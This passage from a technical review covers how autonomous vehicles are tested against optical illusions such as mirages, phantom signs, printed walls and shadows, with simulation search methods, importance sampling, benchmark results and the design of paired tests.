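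*Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 123 descriptions from UN vehicle regulations, NHTSA crash data and a public CARLA benchmark. The models wrote scripts in Scenic, a programming language for driving scenes. The method builds each script piece by piece and gives the model examples of working code. With Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, 94 of the 123 scripts (76%) ran in the simulator. A person then compared each working scene with its description, and the average match was also 76%. Multiplying the two percentages gives an overall accuracy of 58%.

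Results depended heavily on the method, and also on the model. With the same model, two earlier methods produced only 37 and 20 working scripts, and the model produced none without examples or guidance. Gemini 3 Pro reached 60%, DeepSeek-V3.2 no more than 15%, and five smaller open models between 0% and 1.6%. Newer models would probably do better. Moving objects were the weakest part of the working scenes. They matched their descriptions only 58% of the time, and they are usually what makes a scene dangerous.

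A script that runs is not necessarily a valid test. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that language models can produce scenarios with correct syntax that make no sense on a road. *LLM-based Realistic Safety-Critical Driving Video Generation* (2025) counts a script as successful only if it runs and produces the requested type of collision. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) tests the Autoware driving software with scripts based on crash reports. The scripts exposed failures such as running red lights and unsafe overtaking, and human assessors agreed with the automatic failure detector.

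All these results concern translation, since a person or a crash report had already supplied the hazard. Illusions add another difficulty because a script can run without errors and still not produce the illusion. A model asked for a mirage can write a script for a hot, clear noon, but CARLA still draws dry asphalt. The evaluator therefore has to look at the simulated image before counting the scenario as valid.

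### Searching for failures

With a working scenario, an evaluator could simply try every combination of settings, but the number soon gets out of hand. Six of the settings in the mirage specification vary continuously. Ten values of each make a million combinations, and at 30 seconds a run, one run of each would take almost a year of simulated driving. Automated search tries to reach the failures sooner:

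1. The evaluator writes a scenario with parameters, such as road temperature and crest radius, and sets a range for each.
2. The evaluator chooses a danger score that rises as a run gets closer to failure.
3. The algorithm tries a few random combinations and scores them.
4. It uses the scores to choose the next runs, for example by making small changes to the most dangerous combinations so far.
5. It repeats this until the time runs out, and saves every failure.

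Whether the search works depends largely on the danger score. "Crash or no crash" is a poor score because almost every run gets the same result, so the algorithm has nothing to guide its choice of the next scenario. When another car cuts in, a better score is the shortest time to collision during the run. For a mirage, it could be the software's confidence in an obstacle that isn't there. In an invented example, that confidence is 0.1 on a flat road, 0.3 on a gentle crest, and 0.6 on a sharper crest with the sun ahead. The algorithm would then run more scenarios with sharp crests and the sun ahead, and after a few hundred runs it might find conditions that make the car brake.

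A search like this can get stuck in one dangerous region. Simulated annealing reduces the problem by accepting less dangerous combinations, often at first and rarely later. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, used a version of it to test Baidu's Apollo driving software on scenarios from Chinese crash records. This search found 84% of the safety-critical scenarios, substantially more than random testing or a genetic algorithm, which creates new runs by combining the most dangerous earlier ones. Such a percentage is meaningful only for a fixed set of parameters and ranges, and it does not include hazards that the scenario leaves out.

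An algorithm can also search for changes in a road's appearance that cause failures. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) uses an image generator to alter how a road looks until mapping software misses a road boundary or detects one that isn't there. The researchers recreated some of these views with chalk on a closed road. They also recorded about 20 minutes of ordinary driving and found frames in which the software missed boundaries near strong shadows. They picked those frames by hand, so the result doesn't give a failure rate, but it suggests that the weakness isn't limited to generated images.

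### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures happen only when several things go wrong in sequence, and a search over starting conditions can easily miss them. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. At each moment of a simulated run, an algorithm chooses small disturbances, such as a pedestrian speeding up or an error in a sensor reading. It learns which to choose by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrated the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

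The usual reward function gives a large penalty to a run that ends without a failure and a penalty of −ln(p) to each disturbance, where p is its probability. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the path to a failure with the smallest total penalty is also the most likely one. Three disturbances with a probability of 1 in 10 each have a total penalty of 3 × 2.3 = 6.9. A single one-in-a-million leap into the road has a penalty of 13.8, so the algorithm receives a higher reward for causing a failure with the three small disturbances.

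*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and used deep reinforcement learning, which found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by the earlier tree search, and used less computation. Lee also describes a differential version that searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another. An evaluator could use it to compare a software update with the previous release.

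The method depends heavily on its model of disturbances. Suppose that model treats sensor errors as independent, with a 1% chance of a false obstacle in each reading. At ten readings a second, a false obstacle that lasts three seconds requires 30 false readings in a row. The probability of that is 10⁻⁶⁰, so the algorithm would never generate it, even though a single mirage could cause all 30. To search for illusions, the evaluator has to add "false obstacle for several seconds" as a single disturbance with its own probability.

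The most likely failure is also a poor guide to total risk. If driving hazards have a heavy tail, thousands of less likely failures could together be far more common.

### Filtering out unrealistic and unavoidable failures

Search algorithms easily find crashes that are no use to engineers. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) observed that adaptive stress testing tends to find crashes that no vehicle could avoid, and to find the same types repeatedly. When they built knowledge of driving into the search, it found a wider range of failures.

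The simplest filter checks a scenario's physics. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) flags any moment when the other car accelerates or brakes at more than 7 metres per second squared, or corners at more than 3. For an optical scene, the equivalent checks are that shadows point away from the sun and that a mirage starts no closer than the formula allows.

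A harder question is whether the vehicle could have avoided the crash. Suppose another car cuts in 20 m ahead, travelling 10 metres per second slower. If the vehicle takes half a second to react, it uses up 5 m of the gap and has to slow by 10 metres per second within the remaining 15 m. That requires braking at 10²/(2 × 15), or 3.3 metres per second squared, which is easy. If the gap is only 10 m, the vehicle has to brake at 10 metres per second squared, which is more than most cars can manage. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts cut-in tests by the braking they require and discards the trivial and impossible ones.

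Xiao and colleagues use a reference driver based on the "careful and competent" driver in UN Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping. They replay each crash with the other car moving exactly as before and the reference driver controlling the self-driving vehicle's braking. If the reference driver avoids the crash, they count the original crash as the system's failure. Their comparison of four scenario generators shows how much this check matters.

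| Generator | Crashes the reference driver would have avoided | Time steps with implausible motion |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 13% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

Only about seven of every 100 crashes from STRIVE were evidence against the driving system. The researchers designed CARS, their own generator, to meet this criterion, so its lead is not surprising. Its exact figure also varies with the reference driver and the data. Two alternative driver models put CARS at 79.7% and 97.1%, and its figure under the main model fell to 57.5% on data from German roundabouts. The reference driver can only brake, so a crash that steering would have prevented counts as unavoidable. Liu and colleagues note that defensive driving can also prevent a conflict from arising, for example by not lingering in another car's blind spot.

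The reference driver needs a further adjustment for illusions. It is a formula that receives the true positions of other vehicles, so illusions don't affect it. That makes it a fair standard for phantom obstacles, because a vehicle can always avoid braking for a printed cyclist. It is less fair when low sun hides a red light, since a careful human might also miss the light. A fairer reference for glare would have the same reduced view as the vehicle being tested and slow down because of it.

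After applying these filters, the evaluator should group the remaining failures by cause, so that fifty crashes on the same crest count as one finding. The evaluator can then repeat one failure from each group in a different simulator or on a test track to check whether the original simulator's graphics caused it.

### Estimating how often failures happen

The search finds failures but doesn't show how often they would happen, because the algorithm chose the runs for being dangerous. Importance sampling corrects for that choice when estimating how often a vehicle will crash. The estimate also includes unavoidable crashes, which the search leaves out because they are useless for finding faults.

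Let x stand for everything that varies in a run, P(x) for how often x occurs on real roads, and I(x) for the outcome, which is 1 if the run ends in the event of interest and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of the event is

p = Σ P(x)·I(x).

If an event has probability p in each run, the evaluator can expect np events in n ordinary runs, give or take about √(np), so the relative error is about 1/√(np). If p is one in a million, reducing that error to 10% requires about 100 events, and therefore about 100 million runs.

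Now suppose a biased sampler produces x with probability q(x) instead. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ q(x)·[P(x)/q(x)]·I(x).

The evaluator can therefore draw runs from the biased sampler and count each event as w = P(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The expected average is still p. If the sampler produces the event in one run out of ten and the weights are constant, each event counts as 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 0.00001. The relative error is √((1 − 0.1)/(0.1·n)) = √(9/n), which falls to 10% at n = 900, about 110,000 times fewer runs than sampling directly from P would need. The evaluator expects 90 events in those 900 runs, which gives an estimate of 90 × 0.00001/900, or one in a million.

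In practice the weights vary. Suppose nine-tenths of the risk comes from sudden cut-ins and one-tenth from wrong-way drivers. The sampler produces cut-ins in one run in ten and wrong-way drivers in one run in 10,000, and every such run ends in a crash. Reaching a 10% error now takes about 10,700 runs. An evaluator who stopped at 900 would have a 91% chance of never meeting a wrong-way driver, and in that case would report about 0.9 in a million with a small error bar. A single wrong-way crash would more than double that estimate.

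The calculation also assumes that P(x) is right. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) trained simulated traffic on recorded vehicle movements so that its dangerous encounters would match reality. Liu and colleagues make simulated drivers occasionally overlook a neighbouring vehicle, and adjust how often this happens until the mix of crash types matches real statistics.

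### Adversarial traffic and dense reinforcement learning

Importance sampling gets harder as scenes become longer and busier, as *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* also notes. The weight of a run is the product of P/q for every choice the sampler makes. If the sampler alters ten vehicles at each of 300 steps, the weight is a product of 3,000 ratios, and small variations in those ratios multiply into enormous variations in the weight. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, solved much of this problem by leaving the traffic natural almost all the time. Only selected vehicles make hostile moves, at selected moments, so nearly all the ratios are exactly 1.

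That method relied on hand-written rules for choosing the moments. In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose them in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at the related task of causing as many crashes as possible, because crashes are so rare that most of the training data contains nothing useful. Their dense version deletes the moments when no crash is likely within a short time, such as a second, and joins the remaining moments together. This removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the same training method then worked.

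In the finished test, the network sets the probability that the most threatening nearby vehicle makes a dangerous move. Training penalises crashes with large weights because they make the estimate noisy. The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
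| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car with virtual traffic, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car with virtual traffic, Mcity | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The strongest evidence comes from the 400 m highway, where Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in ordinary traffic. The simulated vehicle crashed in 3.2 of every thousand runs with trained traffic and 1.6 of every ten million with ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two estimates agreed within their margins of error. If the weights had been constant, the trained traffic would have needed only about 9,300 runs, so the variation in weights increased the number of runs needed tenfold. The largest speed-ups, on the tracks, could not be checked directly in this way because nobody could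 have made 25 million real runs.

Later work has built on the method. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that produces chains of unlikely events and exposes different failures in different vehicles. Liu and colleagues propose a two-part independent assessment that does not need access to the vehicle's software. One part resembles a driving test, with set tasks, such as responding to another vehicle cutting in, at various levels of difficulty. The other estimates the crash rate using adversarial traffic and importance sampling.

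Liu and colleagues justify the driving test with a finding that more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a good reason not to test only strange scenes. But edge cases may still matter, because a scene that looks ordinary in a crash report can be an edge case for the software.

### Risks that the sampler leaves out

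Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if the sampling distribution q(x) is above zero wherever a crash is possible. Feng and colleagues state this condition and note that their tests mainly vary the other vehicles and the shape of the road. They suggest adding weather and other conditions later. Until those are added, the crash rate from such a test leaves out crashes caused by mirages, glare and reflections.

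This can be misleading. Suppose the true risk of a dangerous event is 5 in a million runs, with 1 in a million due to traffic and 4 in a million due to mirages, which appear in one run in 10,000 and cause a dangerous event in 4% of those. The sampler varies only the traffic.

| Runs | Estimate | Standard error | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 in a million | 10% | 5 in a million |
| 90,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 5 in a million |

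More runs narrow the error bar around an estimate that is still five times too low. The error bar reflects only random variation among the scenes that the sampler can produce, and no result from those scenes would reveal that others are missing. A simulator can cause the same problem even when the sampler includes the right scene, as the overly clean depth data did in the model-car tests.

To include the mirage, the evaluator needs a simulator that can draw one and a separate batch of runs in which it always appears. At a 4% failure rate, 2,400 runs measure that rate to within 10%. Multiplying the failure rate by the frequency of mirages, one in 10,000, gives the missing 4 in a million. That frequency has to come from weather records and road surveys, and if mirages are twice as common, the risk they add doubles. For any hazard that the simulator can't yet reproduce, the evaluator should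 name the omission beside the result, as in "crash rate excluding glare and reflections".

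## Measuring how much an illusion degrades driving

The quickest way to test an illusion's effect on a car is to stage it on a closed road and film the result. A filmed failure proves that the car can fail, but not how often it would, and without a comparison run it doesn't prove that the illusion caused the failure.

### Phantom pedestrians and stop signs

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested driver-assistance systems against "phantoms", their term for flat pictures that the software takes for real objects. In one test, a Tesla Model X on cruise control approached a picture of a pedestrian projected onto a closed road. The car treated the picture as an obstacle and slowed from 18 mph to 14 mph.

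The team also hid a stop sign in an ordinary advertisement and played the advertisement on a 42-inch television in a campus road. The sign appeared in one corner of the screen for half a second, and Autopilot stopped the car. A sign shown for 125 milliseconds could have the same effect, and a driver might easily miss one that brief.

To find out how long a sign has to be visible for the car to recognise it, the researchers parked the car in front of a screen and played 24 videos at 24 frames a second. The sign appeared for one frame at a time in the first video, two in the second, and so on. The Tesla recognised every sign that stayed up for more than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames. This test is better evidence than the filmed stops because it varies only how long the sign appears, is repeated and produces a rate. But the car was parked, so the test measures recognition and can't show whether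 the car would have braked.

The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which did not detect the phantoms. Nassi and colleagues think the car braked anyway because of a "better safe than sorry" policy that lets the camera alone trigger the brakes.

A speed-limit sign projected onto a tree also fooled the Mobileye 630, a camera system that warns drivers. Mobileye replied that its system had detected an image of a road sign and that this was good enough. That is a fair defence of the sign reader, but the driver still gets the wrong speed limit.

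These cars and their software are now old, so the results are poor evidence about current Teslas. But researchers still use the method. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), a projector casts false lane lines onto a test track.

### How many real signs a phantom detector rejects

Nassi and colleagues also built a detector that uses only camera images to tell phantom road signs from real ones. When the car's software reports a sign, four small neural networks each check one property:

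- The context network sees the surroundings with the sign blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network looks for unrealistic textures, such as bricks or leaves showing through the sign.
- The light network checks brightness, because a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one reflects.
- The depth network examines how the image shifts between frames as the car moves.

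A fifth network combines their findings and decides whether the sign is real.

The group's first preprint, also called *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), described a simpler detector that checked only context, surface and reflected light. It caught 97.6% of phantoms and wrongly rejected 2% of real objects. If phantoms are very rare, most of the objects it rejects will be real. For example, if a car met one phantom for every million objects, the detector would probably catch the phantom but would also reject about 20,000 real objects.

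The four-network version caught 99.4% of phantoms and rejected no real signs. But the researchers chose the threshold to get zero false rejections, and the test set contained only 5,108 images, some of them phantoms. Even if every image had shown a real sign and the threshold had been fixed in advance, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.06% on the rejection rate, or nearly 600 per million real signs. To support a claim of less than one per million, the detector would have to accept about 3 million real signs without an error.

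The test images also came from the same collection as the training images. The team had recorded that collection at night with phantoms on nine surfaces, so the test results can't show how well the detector handles a printed poster at noon.

The harm from the rejections depends on how the car responds. If it ignored every rejected object, it could drive past a real stop sign, but slowing down and checking again from closer up would mean that most mistakes delayed the car by a second or two.

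### The painted wall

In March 2025 Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, drove a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot at about 40 mph toward a freestanding wall with a picture of the road ahead on it. The Tesla went straight through the wall, while the comparison car, a Lexus RX with an added lidar, stopped (Rivard, 2025, *Tesla’s Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober*).

Tesla supporters objected that Autopilot had been off. Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash* found from the footage that Autopilot was on during the approach and switched itself off a fraction of a second before impact. Rober then posted the raw video and, NDTV reported, said Autopilot had disengaged 17 frames before the car hit the wall, while his feet were off both pedals.

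Autopilot switched off too late for the disengagement to have caused the crash. At 24 frames a second, 17 frames last 0.7 seconds, and a car at 40 mph covers about 13 m in that time. At a higher frame rate, the distance would be shorter. Even braking hard at 6 metres per second squared, the car would have needed about 27 m to stop, so it was already too close when Autopilot switched off.

Electrek adds that the US regulator found a similar pattern when it investigated Teslas that had hit emergency vehicles. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact. An evaluator should therefore decide before the test how to count late disengagements, and record the system's status throughout. Otherwise, a crash might not be counted against a system that switched off just before it.

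Another objection was that Rober should have used Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system. A reader of the blog by Brad Templeton (2025), who writes about self-driving cars, pointed out that many older Teslas were still in use. Templeton replied that nobody should expect Autopilot to handle such a wall, and that the video should have tested the newest system. Testing Autopilot is relevant to people who share the road with older Teslas, but a test of the newest system is better evidence of what cameras can do.

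Critics also pointed to the lidar company Luminar, which had equipped the Lexus. Futurism reported that another YouTuber, Kevin Paffrath, had accused Rober of taking Luminar's money. Even if there was no conflict of interest, the comparison can't isolate the effect of lidar. The two cars came from different manufacturers and ran different software, and either difference could explain why only one stopped.

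Later that month another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with Full Self-Driving switched on. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that an older Model Y failed on every attempt and a newer Cybertruck stopped every time. Paul braked the Model Y by hand because its display "was not seeing the wall", as Futurism quoted him. Braking by hand was sensible because a truck was holding the wall up, but it leaves a small chance that the car would have braked late.

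The Cybertruck had better cameras, a newer computer and newer software, so the test can't show which of them changed the result. A few stops are also weak evidence of reliability. If a car stops five times out of five, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence.

Tesla has since replaced the software used in these tests. Lambert (2026), in *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping*, reports that some older cars now run version 14.1 Lite, and that one owner's car drove over a log at 32 mph. The owner's video shows neither an illusion nor a controlled test, so the wall experiment will have to be repeated to find out how today's cars handle it.

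Neither wall test included a run at a plain wall of the same size. If a car stops for the plain wall but drives into the printed one, the picture caused the failure, whereas a car that drives into both has a general problem stopping for walls.

### Paired routes in Fail2Drive

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a benchmark based on comparison runs. It contains 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator, with an average route length of 219 m. The two routes in a pair have the same location, traffic and destination. One uses a standard CARLA situation, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, and the other changes it, for example by replacing the pedestrian with an elephant. The changes fall into 17 classes, including oddly parked cars, partly covered stop signs and walls across the road.

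Many driving models are trained and tested on the same CARLA scenarios. In *Mowing Down Simulated Elephants Could Help Self-Driving Cars Prepare For the Chaos*, Landymore quotes Geiger's objection: "What looks like strong benchmark performance may just be strong memorization." Fail2Drive therefore forbids training on its scenarios but allows training on other driving data or on general images and text.

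The researchers ran seven learned models three times on every route. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded.

| Model | What it receives | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | 7.7 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | 8.7 | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | 6.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 14.0 | 19.8% |
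| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | 24.3 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | 17.4 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | 27.0 | 31.8% |
| Expert program | True object positions | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.7 | 1.8% |

The headline result, an average fall of 22.8% across the seven learned models, is a relative change. In absolute terms, average success fell 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%.

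The expert program follows hand-written rules and gets its information directly from the simulator. Its 95.3% success rate shows that nearly all the changed routes are physically possible to complete. The program doesn't use camera images, so its success rate doesn't show whether they contain enough information to complete the routes. An evaluator could check this by having people drive the same routes using only the camera view.

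Percentage changes can be misleading when a model's starting score is low. On routes that required steering around an unfamiliar obstacle, UniAD's combined score rose by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13 out of 100. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore based their detailed analysis on HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0, the four models that scored above 70 on familiar routes.

These four performed well when the change affected only the appearance of something they already slowed down for, with their combined scores falling by an average of 7.2%. The scores fell by 33.6% when they had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles. The largest fall, 53.6%, came on routes that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road or following pedestrians along it.

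### Why lidar did not help at the wall

Fail2Drive's version of the painted wall blocks the whole road for 60 seconds, and the car has to wait until it disappears. In four cases out of five, the wall displays a printed road scene. All four models, including TransFuser++, which has lidar, scored around 100 on the matching route and 0 with the wall.

The picture partly fooled SimLingo, which in one run planned its path along the printed road and identified a car in the photograph. But the matching route is an empty road, so comparing the two routes measures the combined effect of the wall and the picture.

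Other details suggest that the models would have failed even without a picture. The combined score is 2DS/(D + S), where D is a driving score and S is the success rate. A score of 0 means no run succeeded, so the models must have failed at the plain brick wall too. PlanT 2.0 receives a list of object positions and no images, so a picture could not have affected its driving.

TransFuser++ feeds camera and lidar data into the same neural network, which learned to drive from CARLA demonstrations. Every obstacle in its training could be passed, so the training data had no examples of stopping and waiting for a road to clear. Lidar can measure the distance to a wall, but a network trained this way is unlikely to have learned to stop in response to that measurement.

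Other scenarios show two separate weaknesses that a better sensor would not fix. When an unfamiliar obstacle stood in the lane, TransFuser++ failed to detect it, even though it was clearly visible in the lidar data. In another scene, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive at full speed.

TransFuser++ also appears to have relied on specific objects. Its score on a standard roadworks scene fell from 33 to 0 when the researchers removed the main warning sign. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the traffic cones but left the large sign in place. Both models seem to have learned to change lanes for particular objects without learning that cars can't drive through solid objects.

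A separate rule to brake for any solid surface across the planned path would probably have stopped TransFuser++ at the wall. The rule would also have to ignore spray and steam, which can reflect lidar beams. Rober's Lexus stopped because its software acted on its lidar data, and buying a lidar sensor doesn't guarantee that a car's software will do so.

Fail2Drive also includes a class with the opposite illusion, in which a picture of a running child or a red light appears on an advertisement or bus stop and the car should drive past. This class belongs to a group of harmless distractions that the four models handled well, although SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10% slower on average in that group. The group also includes mailboxes and roadworks beside the lane, so its average doesn't measure how the models respond to pictures specifically.

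### Shadows, reflections and lane lines

Unlike printed walls, which are rare, shadows across lane markings are an everyday hazard. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* introduces LanEvil++, a set of 94 simulated scenes with 14 types of disturbance at five levels of severity. Each scene has a clean version for comparison.

The researchers trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 clean images from the simulator, then tested them on 50,292 other images. Without this training, an evaluator might blame the shadows for errors that the simulator's graphics caused. One detector, trained on a dataset of real photographs, scored 97% on that dataset but only 48% on LanEvil++. It scored 63% there after further training on clean simulated images.

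The main results use two measures. One is accuracy, the share of points along the lane lines that the detector places within 20 pixels of the correct position. The images are 1,280 pixels wide and cover 90°, so 20 pixels correspond to about 0.9 m at a distance of 30 m. A detector can therefore misplace a lane line by about that much at that distance and still score 100%.

The F1 score is stricter than accuracy. It counts a lane line as found only if more than 85% of its points are correct, and it penalises both missed lines and false detections. Suppose a detector places 88% of a line's points correctly on a clean road and 83% in shadow. Accuracy falls by five percentage points, but F1 now counts the whole line as missed.

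On average, the disturbances lowered the detectors' accuracy by 5.27 points and their F1 by 10.49 points. The last column of this table covers four vision-language models, which answer written questions about the scene. A language model grades their answers out of 100.

| Disturbance | Types | Accuracy lost | F1 lost | Answer score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Streetlight, fence, rail, wire | 7.2 | 12.8 | 0.6 |
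| Reflection | Sunlight, streetlight, vehicle | 6.9 | 13.4 | 2.9 |
| Traffic obstruction | Pedestrian, vehicle, bicycle | 3.0 | 7.2 | 3.3 |
| Road damage | Crack, repair, tyre marks, guard rail | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

Shadows reduce accuracy the most, but reflections reduce F1 slightly more than shadows do, and traffic illusions are worst for the vision-language models. Which illusion is worst depends on the system and the measure, so an evaluator should not drop a category from the test list because a different kind of model handled it well.

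The losses also rise steeply with severity, which the averages don't show. The lane detectors lost 2.51 points of accuracy and 6.94 of F1 on the mildest images, and 19.07 and 33.89 on the most severe. If all five severity levels had equal weight in the overall average, the middle three would have to average a loss of only 1.6 points of accuracy, less than the mildest level, so mild images presumably have most of the weight. A developer deciding whether a car can drive safely in low winter sun should look at the severe results.

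### Misleading marks and hidden ones

LanEvil++ calls all 14 types illusions, but some of them just hide the lane lines. If a bicycle blocks a line, a person looking at the same image couldn't see the line either, whereas a fence shadow can resemble a line where none exists. Tyre marks, cracks and repair seams can also look like lane markings, so they fit the definition of an illusion when the software misreads them. Glare from reflections may hide a real line or create a bright streak that looks like one.

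A car should respond differently to a hidden line than to a false one. If traffic hides a line, the car can rely on the road edge, a map or the part of the line it saw earlier. If a shadow creates a false line, the car has to ignore something clearly visible to its camera. An evaluator should report missed lines and invented lines separately, because F1 combines them into one score.

With each category weighted equally, the average accuracy loss increases from 4.9 points to 5.6 when traffic obstruction is left out. Traffic obstruction is still worth separating, because otherwise a developer could improve the overall score by working only on the handling of lines hidden by traffic, while the car still followed shadows.

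### From wrong lines to wrong driving

A misplaced lane line is dangerous only if it changes where the car goes. LanEvil++ includes closed-loop tests of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and LMDrive, a driving model that follows natural-language instructions. Each system drove eight of the scenes five times.

The researchers counted a failure when the vehicle moved more than 0.285 m sideways within 2.5 seconds. This limit is sensitive, since a car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m to spare on each side and can exceed the limit while staying well inside the lane. Some runs did end in crashes, including one in which tyre marks led OpenPilot into a wall.

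LMDrive's failure rate was 77.5% with the disturbances and 11.25% without them, so the disturbances added about 66 percentage points. The clean runs are needed because a model that already fails 11% of the time would make even a harmless illusion look somewhat dangerous. OpenPilot's deviation exceeded the limit in 92.31% of frames with road damage, but judging how much of that the damage caused requires the same figure for clean roads.

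The "real-world" trials used the small robots mentioned earlier on a tabletop model road. Each robot drove four routes ten times in each condition.

| Robot | Runs completed, no disturbance | Runs completed, with disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| JetBot, with a lane detector | 32 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| LIMO, with vision-language models | 23 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, but much of the danger may come from how the robots steer. The JetBot updated its steering every half second. It turned one way if the detected lane centre was in the left 40% of the image, the other way if it was in the right 40%, and otherwise went straight. A real car can smooth out a brief error by combining many images with a map and its own recent path. The JetBot also travelled at only 0.2 metres per second, so its results are poor evidence for driving at motorway speed.

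Even so, the robot results are a reason not to rely on detection scores alone. The JetBot's lane detector lost about five points of accuracy on average in the image tests, while the robot's completion rate fell by 57.5 percentage points. The scenes and severities differed, so these figures can't be used to predict how many runs a given loss of accuracy will affect, but a small average error can include a large one at the moment the car has to turn.

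In Fail2Drive, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often misjudged which way a parked car was facing but still drove around it. SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios when snow or stickers partly covered the signs. It had recognised most of the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalised. Someone looking only at the score could have concluded that SimLingo had missed the signs.

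Perception tests are still useful for finding the cause of a failure. *The 3D Mirage* (2025), for example, uses 468 photographs of street art and other pictures that appear three-dimensional. The researchers outlined the flat surfaces by hand, which lets them measure how much false depth the software adds inside each outline. This kind of test can identify software that might treat a pavement drawing as a hole, but only a closed-loop run can show whether the car would brake for the drawing.

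### Building a paired test

The two tests in a good pair differ only in the feature under study, which is hard to arrange for a wall with a picture printed on it. To learn whether the picture matters, an evaluator needs to test the car against a plain wall as well as the printed one. The evaluator also needs to test it on an empty road, to check that it doesn't stop there for some other reason.

| Plain wall | Printed wall | Most likely explanation |
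|---|---|---|
| Stops | Drives on | The picture hides the wall |
| Drives on | Drives on | The car fails at walls, whatever is on them |
| Stops | Stops | Neither wall defeats the car in these conditions |
| Drives on | Stops | Chance, or something in the picture that the car brakes for |

Testers could also put the same picture on a building beside the road, where the car should ignore it. This would help them detect a fix that makes the car brake for every photograph of a street.

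Tests that change one thing at a time can miss the effects of combinations. In a small LanEvil++ trial, the lane detector GANet lost an average of 8.9 points of accuracy under two simultaneous disturbances, compared with 7.5 under one. An evaluator should test each effect alone first, then combine those that occur together on real roads, such as low sun and a wet surface.

Tests also need to vary the distance between the car and the illusion. *PHANTOM* (2025), a simulator study of pictures painted in perspective, found that the pictures took effect at close range and that changes in lighting made little difference. A painted wall that fools a car from one spot may look distorted from ten metres further back. A test that uses only the distance at which the picture works best will therefore overstate the failure rate in ordinary driving.

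The analysis should keep the pairs together. Suppose a car completes 85 of 100 routes without an illusion and 70 with it. The 15-point fall could arise like this:

| | Succeeds with illusion | Fails with illusion |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without illusion | 65 | 20 |
| Fails without illusion | 5 | 10 |

The 75 pairs with the same result in both runs provide no evidence about the direction of the effect. The illusion made the result worse in 20 of the other 25 pairs and better in 5. If the illusion had no effect, each of those 25 pairs would be equally likely to show a worse or a better result, and a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 245. This comparison is called McNemar's test.

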